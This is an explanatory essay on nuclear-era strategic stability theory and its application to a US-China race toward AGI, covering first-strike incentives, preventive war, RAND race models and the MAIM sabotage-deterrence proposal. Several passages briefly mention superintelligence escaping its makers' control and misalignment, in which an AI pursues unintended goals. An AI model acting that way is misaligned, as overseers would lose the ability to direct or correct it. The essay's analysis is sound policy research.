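# Strategic stability in an AI race: whether rivals mean the same thing by it, and how misperception can cause escalation

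## What strategic stability means

Strategic stability is a condition in which no rival has an incentive to strike first. Some definitions also require that no rival has an incentive to build arms for a first strike. American strategists developed the idea in the 1950s, as the United States and the Soviet Union built up their nuclear forces. It was arguably the reasoning behind the 1972 agreements in which the two governments limited missile defences and long-range missiles. Analysts now apply it to newer technologies, including cyber weapons and artificial intelligence (AI). In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Gavin (2026) asks whether the United States and China today can learn from how the two Cold War rivals avoided nuclear war. The answer depends on what "stability" means, and the terms used to discuss it come from nuclear strategy.

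### Striking first and striking second

Deterrence means keeping a rival from attacking by threatening harm that would outweigh anything the attack could gain. In nuclear strategy, the threat is retaliation. A first strike is the attack that opens a nuclear war, and a second strike is retaliation by forces that have survived an attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958), an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued that deterrence requires "a capability to strike second", because a country with as many bombs as its rival still cannot deter an attack if the rival can destroy those bombs on the ground. Many Western commentators in the 1950s had assumed that two countries with hydrogen bombs would deter each other automatically.

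Wohlstetter used an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would make aggression a folly even for an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Rovere had assumed that the ten bombs would arrive. Even if the Air Force spread the bombers over ten sites and gave each a shelter that could withstand anything short of the crater itself, each bomber would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it. Survival is also only one of six requirements on Wohlstetter's list, and failure to meet any of them would prevent retaliation. The force must also run in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences, and destroy its targets in spite of shelters.

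This was a practical worry. Gerson recounts in *Strategic Stability* (Colby and Gerson, eds., 2013) that American war plans of the early 1950s sent bombers to overseas bases to refuel and load their bombs before flying on to the Soviet Union. Crews parked them close together, next to the fuel tanks, within easy reach of Soviet aircraft. Wohlstetter estimated that a Soviet raid with 120 40-kiloton bombs would have destroyed at least 75 percent of the B-47 bombers at those bases, and perhaps as many as 85 percent.

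Now suppose that each side could destroy the other's forces in a surprise attack. Wohlstetter compared this to a gun duel in a Western, where the man who fires first survives and the man who waits probably does not. The American economist Schelling (1980) used the same picture in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, to distinguish equality from stability. Two men with revolvers are equal, but their balance is stable only if each would live long enough after being hit to shoot back accurately. Then neither gains by drawing first, and neither has much reason to fear that the other will. Vulnerable forces therefore give both governments a reason to strike first, because the enemy can win by doing so and the owner loses the use of its weapons by waiting. Each government also knows that the other has this reason, a predicament that Schelling (1958) had already tried to model in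 *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*. Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin opened their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control* with the same concern about nuclear weapons, that if war came, the side that started it might have an enormous advantage.

A weapon that is vulnerable to attack can therefore make war more likely. In 1958 the United States was preparing to station two new missiles, Thor and Jupiter, in allied countries in Europe to answer Soviet rockets and reassure its allies. Wohlstetter thought they would be poorly suited to retaliation. They would sit within range of far more Soviet weapons than any base in America, press reports suggested that they would have no bomb-resistant shelters, and their crews could not keep the liquid oxygen loaded for long. But the missiles could still be used to strike first, so Soviet planners would have trouble telling what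 they were for and might conclude that the Americans meant to attack. He was sure that this conclusion would be mistaken "in the case of the democracies", but the Soviets could still have acted on it.

Schelling drew the counterintuitive conclusion that a weapon able to kill people but not to destroy the other side's missiles is "profoundly defensive", because its owner gains nothing by using it first. By this reasoning, each side should be glad when the other acquires missile submarines that nobody can find. The same reasoning implies that a force should be judged by how much of it would survive an attack. Two hundred bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as two thousand that each have a ten percent chance of surviving.

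### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Crisis stability is the absence of pressure to strike first once a crisis has begun. Arms-race stability is the absence of pressure to build more or better weapons for fear of falling behind. People often speak as if the two rose and fell together, but Schelling gave an arithmetical example in which they come apart. Suppose that a country needs 100 missiles to survive an attack if its threat of retaliation is to deter, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying the missile it is aimed at. An attacker who spreads M missiles evenly over N targets then leaves about

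N × (1/2)^(M/N)

of them intact. Against 200 targets, the attacker gets the survivors below 100 by firing slightly more than 200 missiles. Against 400 it must fire more than 800, and against 800 more than 2,400. So if both sides have 200 missiles, a few hidden extra ones are enough to upset the balance, while at 800 a cheat would have to triple its force. An arms build-up can make a crisis safer. Schelling himself called this a greatly simplified view and did not think it made a strong case for arms races. It also assumes one warhead per missile. With ten on each, the attacker could send 2,400 warheads on 240 missiles, fewer than a third of the 800 it already owns. The US government gave a reason of this kind in 2010, when it decided to put a single warhead on each of its land-based long-range missiles: the change would reduce the incentive for either side to strike first.

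Missile defence shows how a measure can look protective to its owner and aggressive to everyone else. In the same example, suppose one of the two countries with 800 missiles also has a shield that can stop 100. If the rival attacks with everything it has, 700 missiles still get through, so the shield makes little difference. But if the shield's owner strikes first and leaves the rival with 100 missiles, the shield can stop them all. It is therefore far more useful to a country that strikes first than to one that is attacked first. That is why Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, argued that missile defences complemented preemptive attack, as Schelling recalls in his foreword to Colby and Gerson.

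A country may build missile defences for sincerely defensive reasons. Wohlstetter, who put great weight on second strikes, also wanted some defence of American cities in case deterrence failed. He thought that defences and spoiling counterattacks might raise the number of survivors from 50 million to 120 million. A rival can see the interceptors but can't verify the motive behind them. It can respond by building more missiles, which damages arms-race stability, or by planning to launch sooner, which damages crisis stability.

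### Definitions in current use

Strategic stability has never had a generally accepted definition. Washington and Moscow agreed on a joint one in 1990, but some Chinese scholars doubt that the term fits relations between China and the United States at all. In a chapter in Colby and Gerson, the nuclear-policy analyst Acton cites Edward Warner, a former US arms negotiator, who found people using the phrase in three ways. The narrowest meaning is that nobody has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. Others use it to mean the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and some use it to mean peaceful and harmonious relations in a region or the whole world. People can therefore agree that strategic stability is important while meaning different things by it.

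Acton proposes an even narrower definition. He calls a crisis stable when neither side has a reason, real or imagined, to use nuclear weapons first because it fears that the other is about to. This definition usefully isolates one mechanism. It excludes nuclear use meant to avoid losing a conventional war or to frighten an opponent into concessions. Acton also distinguishes crisis stability from what he calls first-strike stability, which depends only on the technical features of the forces, such as missile accuracy and silo hardness. Cold War analysts built elaborate models of those features because they could quantify them. They paid less attention to panic, bad advice and misperception, which Acton thinks also matter.

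Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, give a broader definition, under which rivals are strategically stable when they deter one another and none has a rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict. This covers any rational motive for escalating, but only escalation to nuclear use. By this definition, Russia and the NATO countries have stayed stable through the war in Ukraine, in which Trinkunas and Lin count more than a million Russian casualties. A state could sabotage its rival's computing centres and start a large conventional war without disturbing strategic stability, as long as nobody had a reason to use nuclear weapons. The definition also leaves out nuclear escalation by a leader who panics. Trinkunas and Lin themselves warn that cyberattacks and precise conventional weapons may soon do damage to a nuclear force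 that previously only nuclear weapons could do, and they doubt that leaders under time pressure calculate as the definition requires.

The number of states involved is a further problem. Greitens (2026), in *The (Elusive) Search for Strategic Stability*, describes the concept as a product of competition between two superpowers, each held back by the risk of nuclear escalation. There are now nine nuclear powers, so a strictly two-sided concept leaves out seven. It fits states with advanced technology but no nuclear weapons even less well. She adds that authoritarian or personalist rulers now control more of the arsenals, that fewer people can correct these rulers' misjudgements, and that the old arms-control agreements have collapsed.

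In an AI race, the most useful core meaning of strategic stability is the absence of an incentive to strike first, because that definition does not specify the weapon or the target.

### How a war can begin

A state attacks preemptively when it thinks its rival is about to strike, within hours or days. American nuclear plans in the 1950s relied on preemption. President Eisenhower wanted the bombers in the air at the first notice of hostile action, because a force that stayed on the ground "might never get off" (quoted by Gerson in Colby and Gerson). A state attacks preventively when it expects its rival to be much stronger later, a forecast that may run for years. In 1951 the United States had 428 atomic weapons and the Soviet Union had 25, and an American attack to keep that gap from closing would have been preventive. A National Security Council report had already ruled out such a war in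 1950 as "generally unacceptable to Americans".

Escalation is the growth of a conflict in scale or violence. It is deliberate when a government chooses to intensify the conflict. Gavin recounts a memo that Schelling sent to President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis of 1961, advising that if the United States used nuclear weapons, it should use them to convey risk and resolve, with the destruction of targets as a side effect. Escalation is inadvertent when the other side reads a deliberate act as more threatening than intended. Soviet commanders, for example, might have mistaken a nuclear strike meant as a signal for the start of an all-out attack. Trinkunas and Lin give a modern example in which a country attacks satellites or communications that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. The attacker means to blind the conventional forces, but the victim concludes that its nuclear forces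 are the target.

Accidental escalation starts with an event that nobody ordered. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a bear set off an intruder alarm at a base near Duluth, Minnesota. At an airfield in neighbouring Wisconsin, the alarm for the outbreak of war sounded instead, and an officer caught the error before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

Writers do not always keep these terms apart. Gavin uses "inadvertent escalation" for any limited conflict that spins out of control, and Wohlstetter counted a government's misreading of enemy intent as a kind of accident, alongside mechanical failures and unstable individuals. Wohlstetter also noted that putting forces on higher alert and dispersing them makes a planned attack less attractive but an accident more likely. One partial remedy was the "fail-safe" rule, under which bombers that had taken off on a warning turned back unless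 they received a specific order to continue, but this could not work for missiles because they could not turn back in flight.

### The terms of the AI race, and two questions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of them, though since September 2026 the US government has also used the word for AI in general. A first-mover advantage is the lasting gain in power that a state expects from being the first to reach a given level of AI. A government that believes in this advantage and expects its rival to reach that level first has the classic motive for a preventive attack. If it also suspects that the rival is about to use the new system against it, it has a motive for a preemptive attack.

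Whether either motive would lead to war depends partly on whether rivals share a conception of stability. Wohlstetter complained that his colleagues assumed Moscow would adopt "Western-preferred Soviet strategies", such as a mass bomber raid over the Arctic that would give plenty of warning. Soviet officers reportedly made similarly convenient assumptions in their own exercises, where they generally let only the attacking side use atomic weapons. A related error is mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival reasons as one does oneself. The Americans also had no single view of stability for Soviet planners to learn. Gavin points out that Schelling and the US government pursued stable mutual deterrence and nuclear coercion at the same time, although stable deterrence depends on removing risk and coercion depends on creating it.

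The other question is whether misperception alone can cause an attack when neither side wants war and neither would gain by striking first. A government that wrongly believes it would gain may be just as likely to attack as one that is right. The two questions need separate answers because governments that agree on a theory of stability can still misread a satellite photograph, while fear may keep both sides from attacking even if their theories differ.

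## How the fear of being struck first can cause a war neither side wants

Schelling's chapter on the reciprocal fear of surprise attack opens with a householder who hears a noise downstairs at night, goes to look with a gun in his hand, and finds an armed burglar. Both men would prefer that the burglar just leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other suspects that he is. Schelling wanted to know whether two governments that both prefer peace could reason their way into a war, or whether one of them would have to panic or blunder first.

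### When striking looks safer than waiting

Suppose two countries in a crisis face the same four outcomes, and each scores them as in the table below. The scores are invented, and each is for the country whose choice is on the left.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 0 | −10 |
| Country strikes | −4 | −7 |

Peace is the best result for both. Even in a successful surprise attack, the attacker loses 4, because some retaliation gets through. Whether a government should attack depends on q, the probability it assigns to the rival attacking. If it waits, it loses 10q on average. If it strikes, it loses 4 when the rival would have waited and 7 when the rival strikes too, for an average of 4 + 3q. Striking has the smaller average loss once q exceeds 4/7, or about 57%.

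Schelling gave the general rule in a footnote. A government should strike when the odds of an enemy attack are higher than the added loss from attacking by mistake divided by the added loss from waiting by mistake. Here, attacking by mistake adds a loss of 4 and waiting by mistake adds a loss of 3 (10 instead of 7), so the odds must be higher than 4 to 3.

If each country's forces become easier to destroy, so that the attacker loses only 1 in a surprise attack, peace is still the best result for both, but the threshold for striking drops to 25%. A government that sees a one-in-three chance of being attacked would have held back before but now strikes, even if its estimate is wrong.

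Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, called this kind of threshold the "critical risk". His formula in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) gives lower figures (40% and 10% with the payoffs above), because he assumed that a first strike has the same result whether or not the enemy is attacking too. He applied it to the unsheltered American missiles in Europe that had worried Wohlstetter. The missiles would make an American first strike much worse for the Soviet Union, so the Soviet critical risk would fall and Soviet leaders would need less evidence of an attack before striking. They would also give Washington more to gain by striking first, so Soviet leaders would think an American attack more likely. Ellsberg thought that if the United States had enough submarines and sheltered or mobile missiles, Soviet leaders might prefer to wait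 even when they were certain that an attack was coming.

### How suspicion spreads

Schelling at first could not build a model in which rational players' fears of being struck first feed on each other, though it seems natural that they should. One side has a small suspicion, the other side suspects the suspicion, and the danger grows: "so he thinks we shall; so he will; so we must".

He gave each player a fixed chance of attacking irrationally, through madness or an error in the chain of command, and let both players know the two figures. With his payoffs, a player would attack if he thought the other was more than 50% likely to do so. If each side had a 20% chance of attacking irrationally, both chose to wait, and the chance of an attack by each stayed at 20%. If one side's chance rose to 80%, both attacked at once. The saner player attacked in self-defence, and the other, expecting this,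 attacked as well. The model produced no outcome between these two. If the householder knows that the burglar isn't frightened enough to shoot, he has no reason to worry about what the burglar thinks he is thinking.

Suspicion builds gradually only if the likelihood of an attack can rise gradually. Schelling described several ways this can happen. A nervous man may shoot without having decided to, and seeing that another man is nervous makes him more nervous. Members of a cabinet may disagree about how much danger justifies war, so a vote for war becomes more likely as the danger rises, but also depends on which members are present.

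Governments also have to guess what kind of rival they face. Schelling's first model excluded this uncertainty by making the odds public, but *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) includes it. The paper models the decision to arm, though the same reasoning can apply to the decision to attack. Each government knows its own preferences but not its rival's, and there is a small chance that the rival will arm whatever happens. That chance is enough to make governments that are nearly as aggressive arm too. This gives somewhat more peaceful governments a reason to arm, and so on.

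Suppose 30% of possible rivals would strike regardless, and the other 70% would strike only if the risk of being attacked reached some threshold. These thresholds are spread evenly between a minimum and 100%, and every government knows the proportions. If the minimum is 57%, as in the first set of payoffs, a 30% risk is too low to make any of the 70% strike, so the expected chance of attack stays at 30%.

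If the minimum is 25%, governments with thresholds between 25% and 30% will strike too. They make up a fifteenth of the 70%, which raises the expected chance of a strike to 35%. Governments with thresholds up to 35% then have reason to strike, so the chance rises to 39%, then 43%, then 47%, and keeps rising toward certainty. It rises only because each side reasons further about what the other must be thinking, without either side moving a missile.

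The tipping point in this example is where the minimum threshold equals the share of rivals that strike regardless. If the minimum threshold is 31%, nothing happens, but if it is 29%, everyone eventually attacks. So a small change in the vulnerability of weapons, or in one government's opinion of another, can have a large effect. A few governments that would never strike first can stop the process. If they make up 10% of possible rivals and the share with thresholds between 25% and 100% shrinks to 60%, the share that attacks stops rising at 50%.

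*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) separates the fear of being attacked from the greed that makes some leaders aggressive even without that fear. Suppose that leaders' costs of aggression are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and that taking advantage of a peaceful neighbour brings a gain of 1. Only the tenth of leaders with costs below 1 are then aggressive out of greed. With that gain unchanged, fear raises the aggressive share to half of all leaders if a peaceful leader stands to lose 9 to an aggressive one, and to all of them if the loss is 11.

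Real leaders probably do not follow such a chain very far. In the example with the 25% minimum, the expected chance takes ten rounds of reasoning to reach 65% and twenty to reach 82%, and Schelling remarked that a player has only so much "intellectual stamina". But a leader who stops after three rounds still raises his estimate from 30% to 43%. A leader who does none of the arithmetic may still feel that the situation is explosive and, in Schelling's words, "respond by exploding".

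Talking can prevent escalation in some of these cases. Baliga and Sjöström proved that exchanging non-binding messages may cut the probability of an arms race from certainty to almost zero if truly aggressive governments are rare enough. Talking does not help when striking first is so advantageous that a country would attack even a rival it trusted. Both countries then face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Communication can also do harm, and in a later paper Baliga and Sjöström argue that a third party who wants a conflict can start one by provocation alone, citing Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000 as an example.

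### False alarms

Schelling's most practical version of the problem involves no irrational leaders. Each country has a warning system that can miss a real attack or raise a false alarm. On a fixed budget, a country can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. If a government requires less proof that a radar signal is an incoming bomber, it will miss fewer real attacks, but it will sometimes launch its own bombers because the radar detected a flock of seagulls.

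Suppose one government comes to think an attack is more likely. It sensibly makes its warning system more sensitive, which raises the chance that it will attack by mistake. Its rival, now in greater danger, makes its own system more sensitive too. Both governments have acted rationally but are less safe as a result. Schelling found that if two countries have identical warning systems and are equally likely to attack deliberately, both would do better with no warning systems at all.

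They could hardly agree to that, because the danger lies mostly in the rules for interpreting the evidence, and no inspector can see how long a government will wait to be sure. If one side broke the agreement, war might be the first sign of it. Schelling thought it more promising to change the equipment. The richer country might pay to improve the poorer one's warning system, or might visibly reduce its own ability to achieve surprise. He compared this to two business partners who distrust each other and put separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, since otherwise they can't do business. But he warned that some technical improvements would lead both sides to accept more false alarms.

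### Attacking before the rival grows stronger

The burglar and the householder fear an attack within seconds, but a government may also go to war over what its rival will be able to do in ten years. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war is costly, so some division of whatever is in dispute should leave both sides better off than fighting. Fearon showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, and found essentially two reasons why rational states might still fail to reach one. The first is that each state knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and has a motive to exaggerate them. The second is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a settlement to war, but one of them will later have no reason to honour it. Fearon traced preventive war to this second reason. In his view, a rival's growth is not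 enough to cause a war, because a growing state that could bind itself to future terms could offer its neighbour a settlement better than war.

In a simple example, two countries dispute something worth 1 unit a year for the next ten years. If one attacks now, it has a 50% chance of winning all 10 units and loses 1 unit in the war, so attacking is worth 5 − 1 = 4 units on average. If neither country is growing, an even split gives each 5 units, so peace is better.

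But suppose that after the first year the rival will be so strong that the declining country's chance of beating it falls to 10%. In a war at that point, the declining country would win 0.9 on average but lose 1 by fighting, so its threat to fight would not be credible and the rival could keep everything. The most it can get from peace is the whole first-year stake, which is 1, so it does better to attack now.

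The rival would gladly promise more than that. If war would also leave the rival 1 worse off, both sides would prefer to war a deal that gave the declining country 4.5 over the ten years and the rival 5.5. But at least 3.5 of the declining country's 4.5 would have to come after the rival had grown strong, when nothing would force the rival to hand it over. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argued that if the shift in power is large and fast enough, the rising side is certain to want to break its promise. The declining side foresees this and attacks while it is still strong.

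The declining country can have a motive to attack without being sure that the rival will rise. Peace is worth 1 if the rival rises and 5 if it doesn't, so the average drops below 4 once the government thinks the rise is more than 25% likely. A government that puts the chance at 30% because of a bad intelligence report has just as strong a motive to attack as one whose rival really is about to overtake it.

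The example leaves out most of what makes governments hesitate to attack. It assumes that victory prevents the rise for the full ten years. A real attack might fail, or might delay the rise by only a few months and leave an enemy that wants revenge. The example also assumes very small losses from war. With losses of 2, the government would have to think the rise more than 50% likely before attacking. With losses above 4, it should not attack even if the rise is certain. The losses from nuclear retaliation would be far greater. The United States had this motive to attack in the early 1950s but did not act on it.

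Powell found the same mechanism behind preventive wars, preemptive attacks, and wars over things that bring future power, such as strategic territory. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that Powell's argument covers preemption because, when striking first brings a great advantage, a country that waits lets that advantage pass to its opponent. Waiting therefore amounts to a large and sudden loss of power. However, the theory does not explain how fighting would solve the commitment problem unless one side destroys the other.

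The historical record is less clear than the theory. The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote in 1954 that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. The idea is much older. Thucydides has the Corinthians complain that the Spartans wait to act until an enemy "has doubled his strength". But Monteiro and Debs (2018) object in *An Economic Theory of War* that economic shifts as large and rapid as the theory requires are "exceedingly rare". Both claims could be true if governments fear such shifts more often than the shifts occur.

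Some writers expect advanced AI to produce a shift of that size. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two explanations to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It finds a significant risk of war, mainly because of commitment problems. A state close to superintelligence could promise to share the gains, but once it had the system, its weaker rivals could not hold it to the promise. The post calls such a war pre-emptive, although the war it describes would be preventive. Writers disagree about how much power the first state to reach advanced AI would gain.

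### Reassurance or firmness

Reassuring a rival may help prevent a war caused by fear, but some rivals are dangerous because they are not afraid enough. In the 1970s the American political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted two models of how conflicts arise, and they lead to opposite advice.

In the spiral model, both countries want security. Most weapons are useful for attack as well as defence, so each country's precautions look to the other like preparations for war. Each knows its own intentions are peaceful and assumes the other knows this too, so it takes the other's reaction as a sign of hostility and arms further. The countries can stop this by showing restraint, choosing forces that are plainly defensive, and perhaps making concessions.

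In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and looks for signs of weakness. War comes when the rival doubts the defenders' strength or willingness to fight. The defenders prevent war by building up visible strength, making firm commitments and refusing concessions, since each concession encourages a larger demand.

The two models differ in the motives they assume the rival has, and a government cannot observe those motives. It sees only that the rival is arming, which both models predict. The government may therefore arm against a rival that was only frightened and turn it into an enemy, or try to reassure an aggressor and give it more time to prepare.

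The disagreement is sharpest over brinkmanship, which Schelling defined as deliberately creating a risk of war that one does not fully control. He compared the brink to a slope that gets steeper and more slippery, where a man may fall without meaning to and drag his opponent down with him. A government might expose both sides to a 1% risk of disaster for each week that its rival refuses to give way. An opportunistic rival may well give way, but if the rival is acting out of fear, the threat confirms that fear. If the dispute lasts a year, the total risk is about 41%.

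The First World War is the favourite example of the spiral model's defenders. Jervis argued, as Baliga and Sjöström recount, that in 1914 each continental power believed that striking first would bring a major military advantage, so even a country content with the status quo felt pressure to attack. The war plans made this worse. Germany planned to defeat France within six weeks, before Russia could finish mobilising, so Russia's mobilisation set off a German attack on France even though Russia had assured Germany that the mobilisation was not aimed at it. This fits the spiral model well, although Baliga and Sjöström concede that subjective readings of history lead to endless disagreement about how wars began.

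The 1930s fit the deterrence model. In 1935 Britain signed a naval accord that limited the German fleet to 35% of the size of the British fleet, believing that trusting Hitler was a risk worth taking. Hitler never intended to respect it. Joseph Goebbels, his propaganda minister, explained in 1940 that Germany had hidden its real goals from its enemies until it was better armed than they were. Britain had also sought a pause in battleship building before the First World War, and Germany had refused. The British government had learned from 1914 to avoid feeding a rival's fears, which left it badly prepared for Hitler.

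Jervis thought the spiral worked partly because governments did not understand it. If he was right, teaching them about it should help. But in Baliga and Sjöström's model, governments understand the spiral perfectly and are still caught in it, because they cannot rule out that the rival is one of the few that would arm regardless.

### Models of the race to AGI

Two RAND publications apply this kind of reasoning to AGI. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country builds AGI and receives a payoff A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If at least one accelerates, both lose c, which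 represents dangers such as misuse of AGI, loss of control over it, or great-power conflict.

A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If c is larger, neither benefits from accelerating alone, and mutual restraint is stable. But mutual acceleration is stable too, because a country whose rival has accelerated loses c anyway and might as well try to win. Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what the other does.

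As an invented example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.2. Accelerating alone then gains a country 24 before c is subtracted. If c is 10, both countries race and get 50 each, when restraint would have given them 60. If c is 30, restraint can last, but only with enough trust. A country loses 6 if it accelerates while its rival holds back, and 24 if it holds back while its rival accelerates. By Schelling's rule, it should therefore accelerate once it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that its rival will. If c is 100, that threshold rises to 76%. A greater danger thus makes restraint more stable, provided that both governments believe in the danger.

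In games that repeat without a known end, players can often sustain cooperation by threatening to punish cheating in later rounds. The arrival of AGI would end this game, so Abraham and colleagues also studied a version in which AGI may arrive in any round. They found that restraint can hold if steady progress brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. They kept the chance of arrival constant, but if both governments came to believe that AGI was close, they would expect fewer later rounds in which to punish cheating, and restraint would be hardest to maintain when it mattered most. Punishment also depends on detection, which is why they strongly emphasize verification.

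The model's strongest assumption is that both countries have the same information and judge the rewards and dangers alike. It does not apply as it stands if Washington sees a prisoner's dilemma where Beijing sees a coordination game, and Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions as something future work should include. The countries in the model also cannot attack each other, so it can explain why two governments would race when both would prefer to go slowly, but not why one would bomb or sabotage the other's computing centres.

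*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a rivalry between the United States and China that includes hostile action. In the simplest version, played once, both economies would grow most if the two countries cooperated, but sabotage is each side's best choice whatever the other does, so they sabotage each other. Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that follow from AGI breakthroughs. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable, even repetition, which helps cooperation in some conditions in Abraham and colleagues' model. Root finds that only dangers that accumulate over time and threaten everyone could create the conditions for cooperation. Examples are misuse, the spread of AGI to more actors, and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend.

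The simplest version has a bleak result because it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. The model would not fit a government that expected its sabotage to bring a ruinous response. Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) want states to use sabotage differently, to deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

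## The view that deterrence works without a shared doctrine

Some strategists don't think rivals need the same idea of stability. Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist who founded structural realism, explained states' behavior mainly by the distribution of power among them and gave little weight to their ideologies or theories of war. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), he argued that nuclear weapons make governments cautious because anyone can work out what the weapons would do. If he was right, Washington and Beijing could hold different doctrines and still deter each other. The proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on a similar idea.

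### Why Waltz thought the calculation was easy

A government planning a conventional war has to estimate how well its troops will fight, whether its allies will join in and how long the enemy can hold out. It often gets these estimates wrong, and both sides may expect to win. Waltz thought a nuclear power faced a much easier question, which is whether any of the enemy's warheads would get through. Suppose a president's advisers disagree about whether a surprise attack would destroy 190 or 198 of the enemy's 200 missiles. The first estimate leaves the enemy ten missiles and the second leaves it two, but the difference hardly matters, because even two missiles could destroy two cities.

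The first set of payoffs in the previous section shows why this would remove a government's need to guess what its rival thinks about deterrence. There, a government lost 4 or 7 by striking first and 10 by waiting while the rival struck. If enough of the rival's missiles always survive a first strike, a government that strikes first loses 10 whatever the rival does. If it waits, it loses 10 only if the rival attacks, so striking is never the better choice, however likely an attack seems.

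What the rival writes about deterrence also matters little. A general staff may declare that it intends to fight and win a nuclear war, but the declaration does not make its capital any less exposed. Waltz thought it ethnocentric to assume that governments outside the West would be too reckless to deter. China tested its first bomb in 1964, went through the Cultural Revolution soon afterwards, and never used a nuclear weapon.

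Waltz himself set three conditions for this argument. Part of a state's nuclear force must appear able to survive an attack, the state must not have to fire early on a warning that may be false, and the weapons must be safe from accidental or unauthorised use. It also helps that everyone has known since 1945 what a nuclear weapon does to a city. Nobody has comparable evidence of what a superintelligence would do to a rival state.

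### How MAIM is supposed to work

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which prepares training data.

They argue that if only one state had a superintelligence, with AI scientists and engineers better than any human ones, it could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond. In a reply to critics that September, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggested that such a state might even undermine nuclear deterrence. They think the most plausible route to this position is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and so produce better AI systems. A lead of a few months could then grow until nobody could close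 it.

If the leading state keeps control of its superintelligence, it can dominate everyone else. If it loses control, the system may endanger everyone, including the leading state's own allies. A rival's survival is at risk either way, so it doesn't need to decide which outcome is more likely or find out what the leading state intends. Promises would not reassure the rival because nothing would hold the leading state to them later, which is the problem Fearon described. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that Russia would be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

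The rival can also counter the threat by sabotaging the project. The most advanced AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI companies have lax security and depend on fragile supply chains. Sabotage could therefore range from covert operations that degrade a training run (the long computation that produces a model) to physical attacks on data centres. The leading state has to assume that its rivals will stop the project before it is finished, so it has little reason to try.

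Strategists call the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project deterrence by denial, because the threat is that the attempt will fail. Nuclear deterrence is mostly deterrence by punishment, the threat of retaliation. As in Waltz's theory, a state is supposed to hold back because of what its rivals can do to it, whatever doctrine they profess. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says this kind of regime could be the default if sabotage is easy enough, but would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and had enough ability to sabotage it.

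### Where shared understanding comes back in

Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (2025), a review of the debate, treats MAIM as both a prediction that states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone advises them to and a recommended set of measures to keep those threats from causing a war. Most of these measures depend on rivals understanding each other.

The clearest case is the escalation ladder, an ordered list of responses that starts with espionage and covert sabotage and ends with open cyberattacks and physical strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to make the ladder clear in advance. They also want each side's readiness to sabotage to be "common knowledge", so that nobody mistakes a limited attack on an AI project for the start of a war. Washington must then know that Beijing would sabotage a bid for dominance, Beijing must know that Washington knows this,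 and so on. This is more demanding than Waltz's condition, which only required governments to know that some warheads would get through. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by proponents of MAIM, says that for MAIM to work, the United States must make its position on rival projects clear.

Rivals would also need some agreement on which AI projects are destabilising and which are ordinary business, and would need to let each other check. They would have to avoid protecting their projects too heavily, since a rival might see this as preparation for a bid for dominance. But a government that has never heard of MAIM, or that suspects it is an American trick, has no reason to leave its most valuable computers exposed.

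Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence effective, including that both sides understand how it works. They point out that few people yet understand MAIM. Governments now regard training a large model as legitimate and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this norm to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but until the norm changes, a state that carries out the threat will look like the aggressor.

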